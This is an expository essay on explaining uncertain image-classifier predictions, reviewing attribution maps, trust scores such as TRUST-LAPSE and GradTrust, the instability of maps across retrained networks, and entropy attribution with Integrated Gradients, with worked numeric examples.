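The simplest way to explain a doubtful prediction is to draw an ordinary attribution map for the predicted class and check whether the highlighted pixels make sense. If a network labels an 8 as a 7 and the map highlights strokes that no 7 has, the viewer learns that the label is suspect and which strokes misled the network. No new method is needed, since the software that explains confident predictions also works on doubtful ones.

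The best argument for this approach is that it uses knowledge from outside the network. A network computes its confidence from the same logits that produced the label, so whatever caused a mistake can also make that confidence high. People know independently what a 7 looks like, and a map lets them compare that knowledge with the parts of the image that influenced the label.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this argument in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, an attribution method that hides random parts of an input and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow "wolf", and the LIME map highlighted the snow. The label and its probability alone would not have revealed that the classifier was relying on snow.

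*Cluster Paths* (2025) has a similar example with four CelebA photographs. For the two that the network classified correctly, the maps mostly highlighted hair. For the two it misclassified, all four attribution methods highlighted eyes, noses and mouths instead. Four images can only illustrate what supporters of the idea expect to see.

### LIME's simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the argument with simulated users. They trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, then declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, as if users knew these shouldn't count. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it.

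The simulated user saw only an explanation of up to ten features. With LIME, the user subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy features and rejected the prediction if the remaining scores favoured the other label. Suppose the scores are 0.3 for "masterpiece", 0.4 for "Friday" and −0.5 for "slow". The sum is 0.2, so the review counts as positive. If "Friday" is untrustworthy, the other two scores sum to −0.2 and the user rejects the prediction.

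Over 100 runs, LIME led to better decisions than three other ways of choosing features, on both sets of reviews and with every classifier tested. The other explanations made users either reject or accept too many predictions.

Accurate reasons can therefore help people reject predictions that rest on bad reasons, at least if they already know which reasons are bad. Nobody has a list of bad pixels for a handwritten 8. The test also favoured attribution methods, because it defined a bad prediction by removing features, which is close to what LIME does. And a bad reason is different from doubt, since the wolf classifier could be entirely confident because of the snow.

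### How TRUST-LAPSE scores an image

The score of 0.44 for the 8 that a network labelled "7" comes from TRUST-LAPSE, the monitoring system of Bhaskhar and colleagues. TRUST-LAPSE takes the network's embedding of a new image, which is the list of numbers in a hidden layer just before the logits, and compares it in two ways with the embeddings of a random sample of training images.

One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the embedding $u$ lies from the centre $\mu_c$ of a class, relative to how widely that class spreads in each direction. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ describes the spread, and the score uses the nearest class:

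$$d(u) = \min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(u-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and the 7s are centred at (0, 0) with a variance of 4 in the first number and 1 in the second. A new image at (2, 2) scores 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5. The second number contributes four times as much as the first, because the 7s vary less in that direction.

The other comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

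$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Bhaskhar and colleagues rescale the two parts where necessary and multiply them. They describe the product as a logical "and", so mistrust should be high only when an image is both far from the training images and unlike them. The formula produces a mistrust score, but in their example pictures a high number means trust.

For continuous monitoring, a second step uses a statistical test to check whether the scores of a run of consecutive images (25 for vision) differ from those of training images. An alarm from this step depends on the whole run, so a map of one image could explain only part of the alarm.

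The main tests measured how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher mistrust score than a random familiar one, where 50% is guessing. The abstract gives 84.1% for vision, but the results table gives 81.4%, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers. The best competing score reached 77.5%. The 3.9-point lead is smaller than the competitor's standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs.

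Bhaskhar and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST digits and used clothing, letters and Japanese characters as unfamiliar images. TRUST-LAPSE reached 96.1%, compared with 89.5% for plain confidence. It was about level with test-time dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and reached 96.3%. When they removed letters that resemble digits, such as "o" and "l", TRUST-LAPSE led dropout by 98.6% to 97.6%. In one version of the digit test, cosine similarity alone reached 98.9%, and including the Mahalanobis distance raised this only to 99.0%.

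These are good results for detecting unfamiliar images, but none of them measures how well the score finds digits the classifier misreads, such as an 8 it labels "7".

### The two handwritten 8s

To explain individual scores, Bhaskhar and colleagues drew ordinary attribution maps with Captum, a PyTorch library, mostly at its default settings. They used a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. GradientSHAP averages gradients between the image and randomly chosen baselines, and they used random images as those baselines. For Occlusion, they used windows of 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 pixels, moved two pixels at a time. The listed settings don't specify whether the maps explain a logit or a probability.

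For the 8 that the network read correctly, with a trust score of 0.95, they judged the maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and GradientSHAP to be good. For the 8 labelled "7", with a score of 0.44, they found that the pixels the same three methods highlighted did not match the class label. Gradient magnitude and occlusion were less useful for both images.

The settings may explain part of that difference. Gradient magnitudes have no sign, and the larger occlusion window, at about an eighth of an MNIST image, could cover evidence for both digits at once.

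The design of the other three methods also favours legible maps, because they multiply gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline. The network received normalised images, in which zero is the average brightness of the training set, about 13% of full white. If the zero baseline was in these units, black pixels were 0.42 below it and white pixels 2.82 above it. With equal average gradients, Integrated Gradients would then give a white pixel a score nearly seven times as large as a black pixel's. Its maps would therefore tend to look like strokes whatever the network had learned, and the agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

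Bhaskhar and colleagues call the comparison a manual analysis. They did not count how many low-trust images had poor maps, and they had no independent evidence of which strokes had caused the doubt. A conference poster by Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee Messer (2022) lists the link between trust scores and attribution quality among its key results, but illustrates it with the same two 8s.

The paper has eight more examples in its appendix. All ten are as follows, with "tsu" being a Japanese character.

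| Image | Network's label | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Horse | Horse | 0.96 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Automobile | Horse | 0.45 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Sunflower | Deer | 0.29 |
| Dress | 1 | 0.21 |
| Tsu | 6 | 0.10 |
| Tsu | 0 | 0.06 |

Every correct prediction has a high trust score and every wrong one has a low score, so a poor map could be associated with either low trust or a wrong label. Separating the two would require correct predictions with low trust and wrong predictions with high trust. Wrong predictions with high trust matter most to someone monitoring a classifier, because the trust score misses those mistakes and a map would have to catch them. It would also help if the people judging the maps didn't know the scores or the correct labels.

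### Whether a mistaken map has to look wrong

When a classifier mislabels an image, an accurate attribution map may still fit the predicted class. Suppose the lower left of an 8 is very faint and the classifier labels it a 7. The remaining strokes include a top curve and a long diagonal, which resemble a 7, and the map for "7" would highlight those strokes. A viewer who checks whether the highlighted strokes fit a 7 would find that they do, and would trust the wrong label.

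Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of this with a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable classes were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21, so it was wrong and unsure. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They concluded that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier, because the mistake was reasonable. A reader who expected doubt to produce an unreasonable-looking map would therefore have missed it here.

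*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) reports the same pattern in a network that identifies trees from photographs of their bark. The network made 88 mistakes, assigning an average probability of 0.55 to the wrong species and 0.20 to the right one. For these images, the maps for the two species highlighted the same patch of bark, which was a sensible region to use.

Some methods often produce such similar maps for rival classes that it is hard to tell which class the highlighted pixels fit. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes, using Grad-CAM and four related methods on four ImageNet networks. In 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network, the study could not show that the two maps typically shared less than half of these pixels. The result also depended on the layer. On one network, all five methods passed this test at one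 layer, but only one passed at a nearby layer. The study used only correctly classified images, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for misclassified ones.

### Class scores and distances

The maps of the two 8s explain the score for the predicted class, whereas the numbers 0.95 and 0.44 come from distances and angles between embeddings. The distance formula uses the nearest class, regardless of which class the network predicted.

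An image's distance from the nearest class can change while its logit stays the same. Let the embedding consist of two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let the logit for 7 equal $u_1$. The 7s in the training set are centred at (5, 1), with a variance of 1 in each direction. An image at (5, 1) has a logit of 5 and a distance of 0. An image at (5, 5) also has a logit of 5, but if the 7s are still the nearest class, its distance is 16. Even a map that explained the logit for 7 perfectly would give a score of zero to pixels that affect only $u_2$, although those pixels cause the entire distance.

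In real networks the two are less separate, since the logits and the trust score depend on the same embedding. A strange stroke may well change both, which could be what happened with the misread 8. But two images are too few to show how often this happens.

### A large test on chest radiographs

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether plausible maps go with correct predictions. They trained two networks to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They examined 303,768 decisions per network across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

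They measured a map's plausibility by how strongly the map concentrates on the chest. The score is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest occupies, so an evenly spread map scores 1. If implausible maps indicate mistakes, correct findings should score higher than wrong ones.

The next table shows how well this measure separated correct from wrong findings for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, with Grad-CAM maps. It also shows the result for the decision margin, which is how far the network's output was above its threshold for reporting a finding. The numbers are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

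| Site | Decision margin | Concentration on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

The maps were uninformative at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, though less so than the margin. When Chapagai and colleagues added the measure to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the first hospital, it never improved the AUROC meaningfully, and their confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi it lowered the AUROC of the DenseNet-121 detector by 0.023, because predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the first hospital but less often wrong in Hanoi.

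The simple rule failed even more clearly for missed findings. When DenseNet-121 failed to report a condition that was present, its map for that condition was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the condition was absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which real evidence fell just short of the threshold.

Part of the explanation is that, in networks like DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM map adds up to the logit minus a constant before negative values are removed. Integrated Gradients has a similar property, called completeness. The total of such a map therefore adds no information beyond the logit, and only the location of the evidence can be new to a viewer. But location did little to indicate errors here, because a confident false finding also rests on strong evidence inside the chest.

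Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of whether a map fits a finding. A radiologist would also consider the highlighted area's shape and its position within the lung. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't rule out that experts could notice something useful in the maps. Still, it is far stronger evidence than the two 8s, and it counts against the idea that a sensible-looking map indicates a reliable prediction.

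### Gradients that signal errors without locating them

Gradients with respect to the network's weights, instead of the pixels, can also help detect likely mistakes. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) introduced a trust score called GradTrust, which is based on how the last layer would have to change for the network to choose another class.

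GradTrust sets up a target with a 1 for each of the ten most likely alternatives to the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. It measures the squared error between the image's logits and this target, then computes how that error changes with each weight in the last layer, which gives one list of gradients per class. The trust score is the largest variance within any one list divided by the average variance within the lists for the ten alternatives.

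Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested GradTrust on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 14 networks. They ranked the photographs by each trust score and measured the area under a curve of accuracy against rank. A larger area means the score is better at separating correct predictions from mistakes. For AlexNet, an old network, the area was 92.1 with GradTrust and 72.9 with ordinary confidence. The areas were much closer for Swin-B, a newer network, at 88.4 and 86.2. A simpler score, the difference between the top two classes, had a larger area than GradTrust on five of the 14 networks.

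GradTrust can't show which part of a photograph caused the problem. In a linear last layer, the gradients for each class are the same list of hidden activations multiplied by that class's error. GradTrust divides one variance by another, which cancels the activations, so its score depends only on the logits. That may be why it often performs much like the gap between the top two classes.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib found plausible causes by looking at the photographs. Several of the pictures that AlexNet misclassified with high confidence and low GradTrust scores contained two labelled objects, such as a horn and a stage. The mistakes of MaxViT, a newer network, more often involved classes that people also confuse, such as parallel bars and handrails. Other pictures had the wrong label in the dataset. Once the score had picked out the pictures, a viewer could have noticed all of this without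 an attribution map.

### Whether uncertain features have negative scores

One could look for doubt in the pixels with negative scores instead of judging the whole map. Brown and Talbert (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, applied common attribution methods to epistemic uncertainty in neural networks. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert measured the correlation between uncertainty and negative attributions, assuming that uncertain features should count against the prediction.

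The assumption is reasonable when an image contains conflicting evidence, like the stroke for class B in the two-pixel classifier. With two classes, any small change that lowers the predicted class's probability raises the entropy of the probabilities, as long as the predicted class has a probability above 0.5.

Schiller and colleagues reply that the assumption may fail for outliers, because an unusual feature can both drive a prediction and make it uncertain. Their example is a model that predicts house prices mainly from size. Its prediction for an exceptionally large house is uncertain because the training data contain few like it, but size is still an important reason for the predicted price.

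Suppose three models fit the training data about equally well and value a house at $1,800, $2,000 and $2,200 per square metre. Their predictions range from $180,000 to $220,000 for a house of 100 square metres, and from $1.8 million to $2.2 million for one of 1,000 square metres. With a baseline of zero, size has a large positive score in all three models, and it also accounts for all of their disagreement.

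The same could happen with a handwritten 7 whose top bar is far longer than any in the training set. The bar may be both the strongest evidence for "7" and the reason several networks disagree about how probable a 7 is. Someone who searched the map for negative pixels would overlook the bar.

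## The case that attribution maps are least reliable when the classifier is unsure

Using a single attribution map to explain a classifier's doubt assumes that the map reflects the image and what the network learned from its training data. Antorán and colleagues argue that this assumption is weakest when the classifier is unsure. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and it may depend more on chance in training than on the image. They give the examples of the random starting weights and the random grouping of training images into batches. If such random factors helped produce the label, an explanation of the label will reflect them too.

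They therefore recommend ordinary attribution only for confident predictions, and their counterfactual method, CLUE, for uncertain ones. They motivate CLUE partly by claiming that chance affects uncertain predictions disproportionately, and they support this claim by citing a study of unfamiliar images.

### How chance gets into a map

The two-pixel classifier, with logit $z = 2a - 2b$ for class A against class B, can show how this might happen. Suppose it has a third pixel, $c$, which is black (zero) in every training image:

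$$z = 2a - 2b + wc$$

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its pixel's brightness, so $w$ stays at its random starting value unless the training procedure also shrinks unused weights. Suppose $w$ is 0.7 in one training run and −0.7 in another. The two classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary images because they agree whenever $c$ is black.

Both classifiers then receive an unfamiliar image with $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=3$. The logit is 4.1 in one run and −0.1 in the other, so the probability of A is 0.98 or 0.48. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $c$ a score of 2.1 or −2.1, which comes entirely from the starting weight. Antorán and colleagues' argument holds exactly here. But one of the two classifiers is confident, so its probability wouldn't show that the map is unreliable.

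Maps of ambiguous images can be unstable simply because the predicted class changes between training runs. Suppose two runs give slightly different weights, $z = 2.2a - 1.9b$ and $z = 1.9a - 2.2b$. For the conflicting input Q, with $a=b=2$, the logits are 0.6 and −0.6, so the first classifier chooses A and the second chooses B. Software that explains the predicted class will then produce (4.4, −3.8) for the first and (−3.8, 4.4) for the second, with every sign reversed. If the user requests the map of class A from both, the maps are (4.4, −3.8) and (3.8, −4.4), which are almost the same. Fixing the class in advance may therefore remove some of the instability in maps of ambiguous images.

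Attribution maps can also be unreliable when the classifier is confident. If two pixels always have the same brightness in the training images, one network may rely on the first and another on the second. Both networks can be confident and correct, yet have completely different maps.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a much more general result. For any classifier with two classes and almost any unrelated, bounded function, there is another classifier that gives the same labels everywhere, but whose gradients match those of the unrelated function except very close to the boundary between the classes. They build it by shifting the unrelated function up or down by a constant within each region that has a single label, which makes the function's sign match the label without changing its gradient.

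The theorem shows that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradient maps. But it guarantees only that the two classifiers assign the same labels, and their confidence may be quite different. It also gives no reason to expect the maps to be less reliable near the class boundary than far from it.

### Maps of unfamiliar images

The study that Antorán and colleagues cite is *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). One of its tests compared attribution maps of Fashion-MNIST images from a network trained on that collection with maps of the same images from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photographs.

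They used two measures on 190 images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixel scores, and equals 0 when the orders are unrelated. The results for Integrated Gradients were as follows.

| Other network trained on | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.69 | −0.003 |
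| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet | 0.67 | −0.002 |

The maps looked fairly similar, but their pixel rankings were unrelated. A network trained on digits can produce a map that looks like a shirt when the input is a shirt, so someone who judges the map by eye may not notice that the network was not trained on clothing.

Part of the visual similarity may come from the method. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, traced an earlier finding that trained and random networks produce similar maps to two choices. The earlier work ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels that score zero only because they equal the baseline. After correcting for both, they found that the Integrated Gradients maps of the two networks were uncorrelated. Fashion-MNIST images have large black backgrounds,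 so counting such pixels could also raise the SSIM there.

This is good evidence against judging a map by its appearance, but weak support for the argument about chance. Networks trained on digits and on clothes have learned different things, so they should rank pixels differently. The comparison also doesn't sort images by how unsure the networks were, and a network trained on digits can be quite confident about a shirt.

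### Retraining image classifiers

In a more direct test, Black and colleagues trained the same network 200 times on Fashion-MNIST and 200 times on microscope images of colon tissue, using a different random seed each time. Accuracy was about 92% on both datasets. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between gradient maps of the same image from different networks and, for comparison, between maps of different images from one network.

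| Images | Same image, different networks | Different images, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Colon tissue | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Changing the seed altered the clothing maps more than changing the image did, but the colon tissue maps were much more stable. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who got an SSIM of 0.70 between gradient maps from networks trained on clothes and networks trained on digits. It would be odd if those maps were more alike than maps from two clothing networks, so the difference probably comes from how each study prepared its maps.

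The averages cover all images, whether classified with high or low confidence. But the Fashion-MNIST networks gave different labels to only about 6% of the images, far too few to pull the average down to 0.25, so the maps must also have differed for many images on which the networks agreed. Black and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that a network's confidence may not indicate whether retrained networks would give the same label.

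How much the maps vary also depends on how much of the network is retrained. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) kept several pretrained image networks fixed and trained only a small final part to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They repeated this training ten times for each network. The maps were mostly stable across the ten runs but agreed only weakly between different kinds of network, even when those networks predicted about equally well.

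Coarser summaries of attribution can be more stable than pixel scores. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how several networks rank regions of an image, and the correlations between their rankings were stable across random seeds.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, measured how attribution scores varied on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of facial expressions. They produced several versions of each prediction in four ways, including training separate networks and randomly switching off units or connections. For each pixel, they computed the mean score, the standard deviation, and the standard deviation divided by the mean.

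In Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's example pictures, a truck and a surprised face, Integrated Gradients varied more between networks than Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals. They concluded that Guided Backpropagation gives more certain explanations. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when the upper layers of a trained network are replaced with random weights. A method that ignores those layers will vary less between networks, so its stability is poor evidence of reliability. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also didn't compare confident images with doubtful ones, a comparison needed to test Antorán and colleagues' claim.

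### Sorting predictions by uncertainty

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did make that comparison, mostly on tabular measurements of wine, beans and rice. They propose measuring epistemic uncertainty before explaining a prediction. If it exceeds a threshold, the system either uses a more thorough attribution method or defers the explanation.

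In one test, they added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the classifiers. These were logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, and random forests, which average many decision trees. The explanations came from SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. If $S$ is the set of real features and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, the share of attribution on real features is

$$\text{signal mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

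Scores of 0.6 and −0.2 on real features and 0.1 on each of two noise features give a signal mass of 0.8. The experiment compared 50 predictions with low epistemic uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random. The high-uncertainty predictions consistently had more of their attribution on the noise features, and the random group fell in between.

This result fits the argument about chance well, because a classifier can relate noise to the label only by accident. But it doesn't show that the explanations were wrong, because an accurate explanation had to give the noise a score if the classifier used it. And when the real features provide little evidence, the same small contribution from noise makes up a larger share of the total.

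Another test added slight noise to the inputs of a random forest and checked whether the feature rankings changed. Rankings were most stable for predictions with low uncertainty, slightly less stable for those with medium uncertainty, and much less stable for those with high uncertainty. This held for all three datasets and all three noise levels.

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested removing up to five features. The output changed less for uncertain predictions, which they take as a sign that the explanations were less faithful. Missing evidence could also explain this result. When doubt comes from missing evidence, as with the blank input R, removing features will change the output little, however accurate the explanation is.

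Aleatoric uncertainty may matter too. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, tested it on ten tabular datasets with a classifier that takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples. They measured how far a SHAP explanation $\phi$ can move relative to a small change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

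A larger $L$ means a less robust explanation. Aleatoric uncertainty from a random forest correlated positively with $L$ on all ten datasets, with rank correlations from 0.14 to 0.56. A measure based on the neighbours' votes correlated negatively with $L$ on three of them. Discarding the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty left only one of those three correlations negative and raised the correlation on the wine data from −0.31 to 0.52.

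Explanations tend to be less robust where classes overlap, but the relationship is moderate and depends on how one measures uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues also recommend rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. Their evidence for this is mainly individual examples, including one MNIST digit whose counterfactual explanation made no sense.

### From tables to images

Most of these results come from data with 4 to 60 features and classifiers unlike image networks. For example, a vote among seven neighbours changes abruptly when one neighbour is replaced, which could exaggerate the instability near class boundaries.

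Pixels also differ from columns in a table because a column such as alcohol content always means the same thing, while a particular pixel may be part of a sleeve in one picture and background in the next. Neighbouring pixels often provide interchangeable evidence, which gives retrained networks more ways to reach the same answer. On the other hand, an attribution score that moves to the next pixel may make no difference to a viewer. It is reasonable to expect the link between uncertainty and instability to carry over to images, but it could be stronger or weaker than in tables.

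Mikriukov and colleagues tested this by adding increasing amounts of noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves. They found a rank correlation of −1.0 between epistemic uncertainty and the stability of the maps. This correlation is between averages at different noise levels, not between individual photographs, so it shows only that noise raises uncertainty and disturbs maps, both of which one would expect. Their examples do suggest that maps are less stable for photographs with higher uncertainty. At the highest noise level, SSIM was above 0.47 for leaves with low uncertainty and about 0.3 for leaves with high uncertainty.

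These tests also keep the classifier fixed and change the input, whereas Antorán and colleagues argue about changes in training. Testing their argument on images would mean retraining a network many times, sorting the images by uncertainty, and comparing how much the maps for a fixed class vary across the retrained networks in each group.

### Instability as a clue to the doubt

One objection is that unstable scores may themselves be useful to a viewer. In the three-pixel example, $a$ scores 2 in both training runs, while $c$ scores 2.1 in one and −2.1 in the other. The disagreement singles out $c$, which is what makes the image unfamiliar. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that uses this idea, with one map showing the average score across an ensemble and another showing the variance.

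The reply works less well for other kinds of uncertainty. If every network gives Q the map (4, −4), the maps don't vary, even though each network gives the classes equal probability. If two pixels always have the same value in the training data, the maps may differ greatly for a prediction that every network makes with high confidence.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro ran removal tests on CIFAR-10 images. With separately trained networks, deleting the pixels whose attribution scores varied most lowered the class score slightly faster than deleting those with the highest average scores, in nine of the ten classes and for both attribution methods. This is probably because pixels with large scores also tend to vary more in absolute terms. A raw variance map may therefore show mostly what matters for the label.

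### Caution or a rule to withhold maps

Withholding explanations of uncertain predictions has a measurable drawback. Mikriukov and colleagues deferred the most uncertain half of their SHAP explanations and counted how many of the remaining ones stayed stable under noise. The first column of figures below follows from the rates they report.

| Data | Stable with no deferral | Stable among those kept | Stable ones withheld |
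|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

For beans and rice, almost every explanation the rule kept was stable, but it also withheld about two in five of the stable ones. For wine, over a quarter of the explanations it kept were unstable. With a neural network classifier and LIME explanations, deferring half of the wine explanations slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold must be set for each dataset and that the approach works poorly when uncertainty varies little between inputs.

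Their alternative, a more thorough attribution method, addresses only part of the problem. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) found that methods that rely on random sampling can give different scores for the same network each time they run. Taking more samples reduces that variation, but the scores still explain only one network. In a tabular experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a neural network caused about eight times as much instability as the sampling did.

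The evidence therefore supports caution about any single map, and some extra when the classifier is unsure. It doesn't support a general rule to withhold maps for uncertain predictions, especially since confident predictions can have unstable maps too. A better precaution is to train several networks, map the same class for each, and check which parts persist. Black and colleagues found that averaging maps over an ensemble made them more consistent, and that larger ensembles improved consistency more.

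## Attributing entropy instead of the predicted class

Training several networks can show which parts of an attribution map are reliable, but the map still explains a class score, so the viewer has to infer from it why the classifier is unsure. Uncertainty attribution explains the uncertainty directly by computing a measure of it, usually entropy, and scoring each pixel by its contribution to that measure.

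Entropy depends on the pixels just as a logit does, so most ordinary attribution methods work on it without changes. But these methods explain why an image is more uncertain than some reference, and the choice of reference can determine which pixels the uncertainty is attributed to.

### Sensitivity analysis

An early version measures how fast the uncertainty changes when one input feature changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses networks that have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Each network also receives a random input that represents influences missing from the data.

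These networks predict numbers, not classes, so their uncertainty is the spread of the predictions. For every test case, Depeweg and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights and 200 values of the random input for each set, which makes 40,000 predictions. The spread between the average predictions of different weight sets is the epistemic part. The typical spread within one set is the aleatoric part. If $u(x)$ is either of these, the sensitivity to feature $i$ over $N$ test cases is

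$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial u(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This is gradient magnitude, with uncertainty as the output and an average over the test data.

In a test on artificial data, one feature determined the target's average and another determined its noise level. The analysis correctly linked the first feature to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatoric uncertainty.

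In a dataset about a ship's gas turbine, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor are the same in every example, so the network learned no effect of either on its prediction. An attribution of the prediction alone would have overlooked them. Yet both had high epistemic sensitivity, because the network had no basis for predicting what would happen if they changed. They resemble the pixel $c$ that was black in every training image.

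The formula describes a network's behaviour over a whole test set and doesn't explain why the network is unsure about an individual case. Depeweg and colleagues also acknowledge that it treats each feature in isolation, which matters when doubt comes from two conflicting strokes.

### A flat gradient where doubt is greatest

The same idea runs into trouble with single images. For the two-pixel classifier with logit $z = 2a - 2b$, the derivatives of the entropy are

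$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a} = -2z\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial b} = 2z\,p(1-p)$$

Input Q, with $a=2$ and $b=2$, has a logit of zero, so both derivatives of the entropy are zero. They are also zero for the blank input R. For input P, which the classifier labels confidently, they are −0.14 and 0.14. A gradient map of entropy would therefore be blank for the two inputs the classifier is unsure about and nonzero only for P.

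This happens because entropy is at its maximum at Q and R, and any smooth function is flat at its maximum. Real images are rarely exactly at the maximum, but gradients can still be small near it. In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), Wang, Joshi and colleagues report that gradients of uncertainty often vanish and produce scattered maps.

The derivatives also show that with two classes, the entropy map adds little to the class map. Each derivative is the derivative of the probability multiplied by $-z$, which is the same for both pixels, so the pattern stays the same. With more classes, the gradient becomes

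$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_k \ln p_k\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Attributing entropy combines the maps of all classes. If a digit could be a 7, an 8 or a 9, one entropy map can cover all three, whereas contrastive maps need a separate comparison for each pair. But the entropy map doesn't show which of the three digits a pixel supports.

### Entropy in Integrated Gradients

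Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on the slope at the image, so it can work at the peak. The only change is to replace the class score with the entropy $H$. Completeness still holds, so the scores sum to $H(x) - H(x')$, the entropy of the image minus that of the baseline. A pixel with a positive score raises the entropy relative to the baseline, and one with a negative score lowers it.

The following figures use natural logarithms, so the maximum entropy for two classes is 0.693 instead of 1 bit. Q and R both have this maximum, and P has an entropy of 0.090.

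With a zero baseline, P gets the map (−0.603, 0). The stroke for A reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.090, which sensibly explains why the classifier is confident. But Q gets (0, 0). Along the path from the blank image to Q, both strokes appear together and cancel at every point, so the entropy never changes. The baseline has the same entropy as Q, so completeness requires the scores to sum to zero.

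A baseline that the classifier is confident about solves this problem, but more than one exists. The next table shows the maps for a blank baseline, one with only A's stroke, and one with only B's stroke.

| Baseline | Q, conflict | R, blank |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0), confident in A | (0, 0.603) | (0.603, 0) |
| (0, 2), confident in B | (0.603, 0) | (0, 0.603) |

If the baseline is a clear A, the map attributes all the doubt about Q to the presence of B's stroke, and if the baseline is a clear B, it attributes all the doubt to A's stroke. Both maps are complete and describe the classifier correctly, but the first explains why the classifier isn't sure of A, and the second explains why it isn't sure of B.

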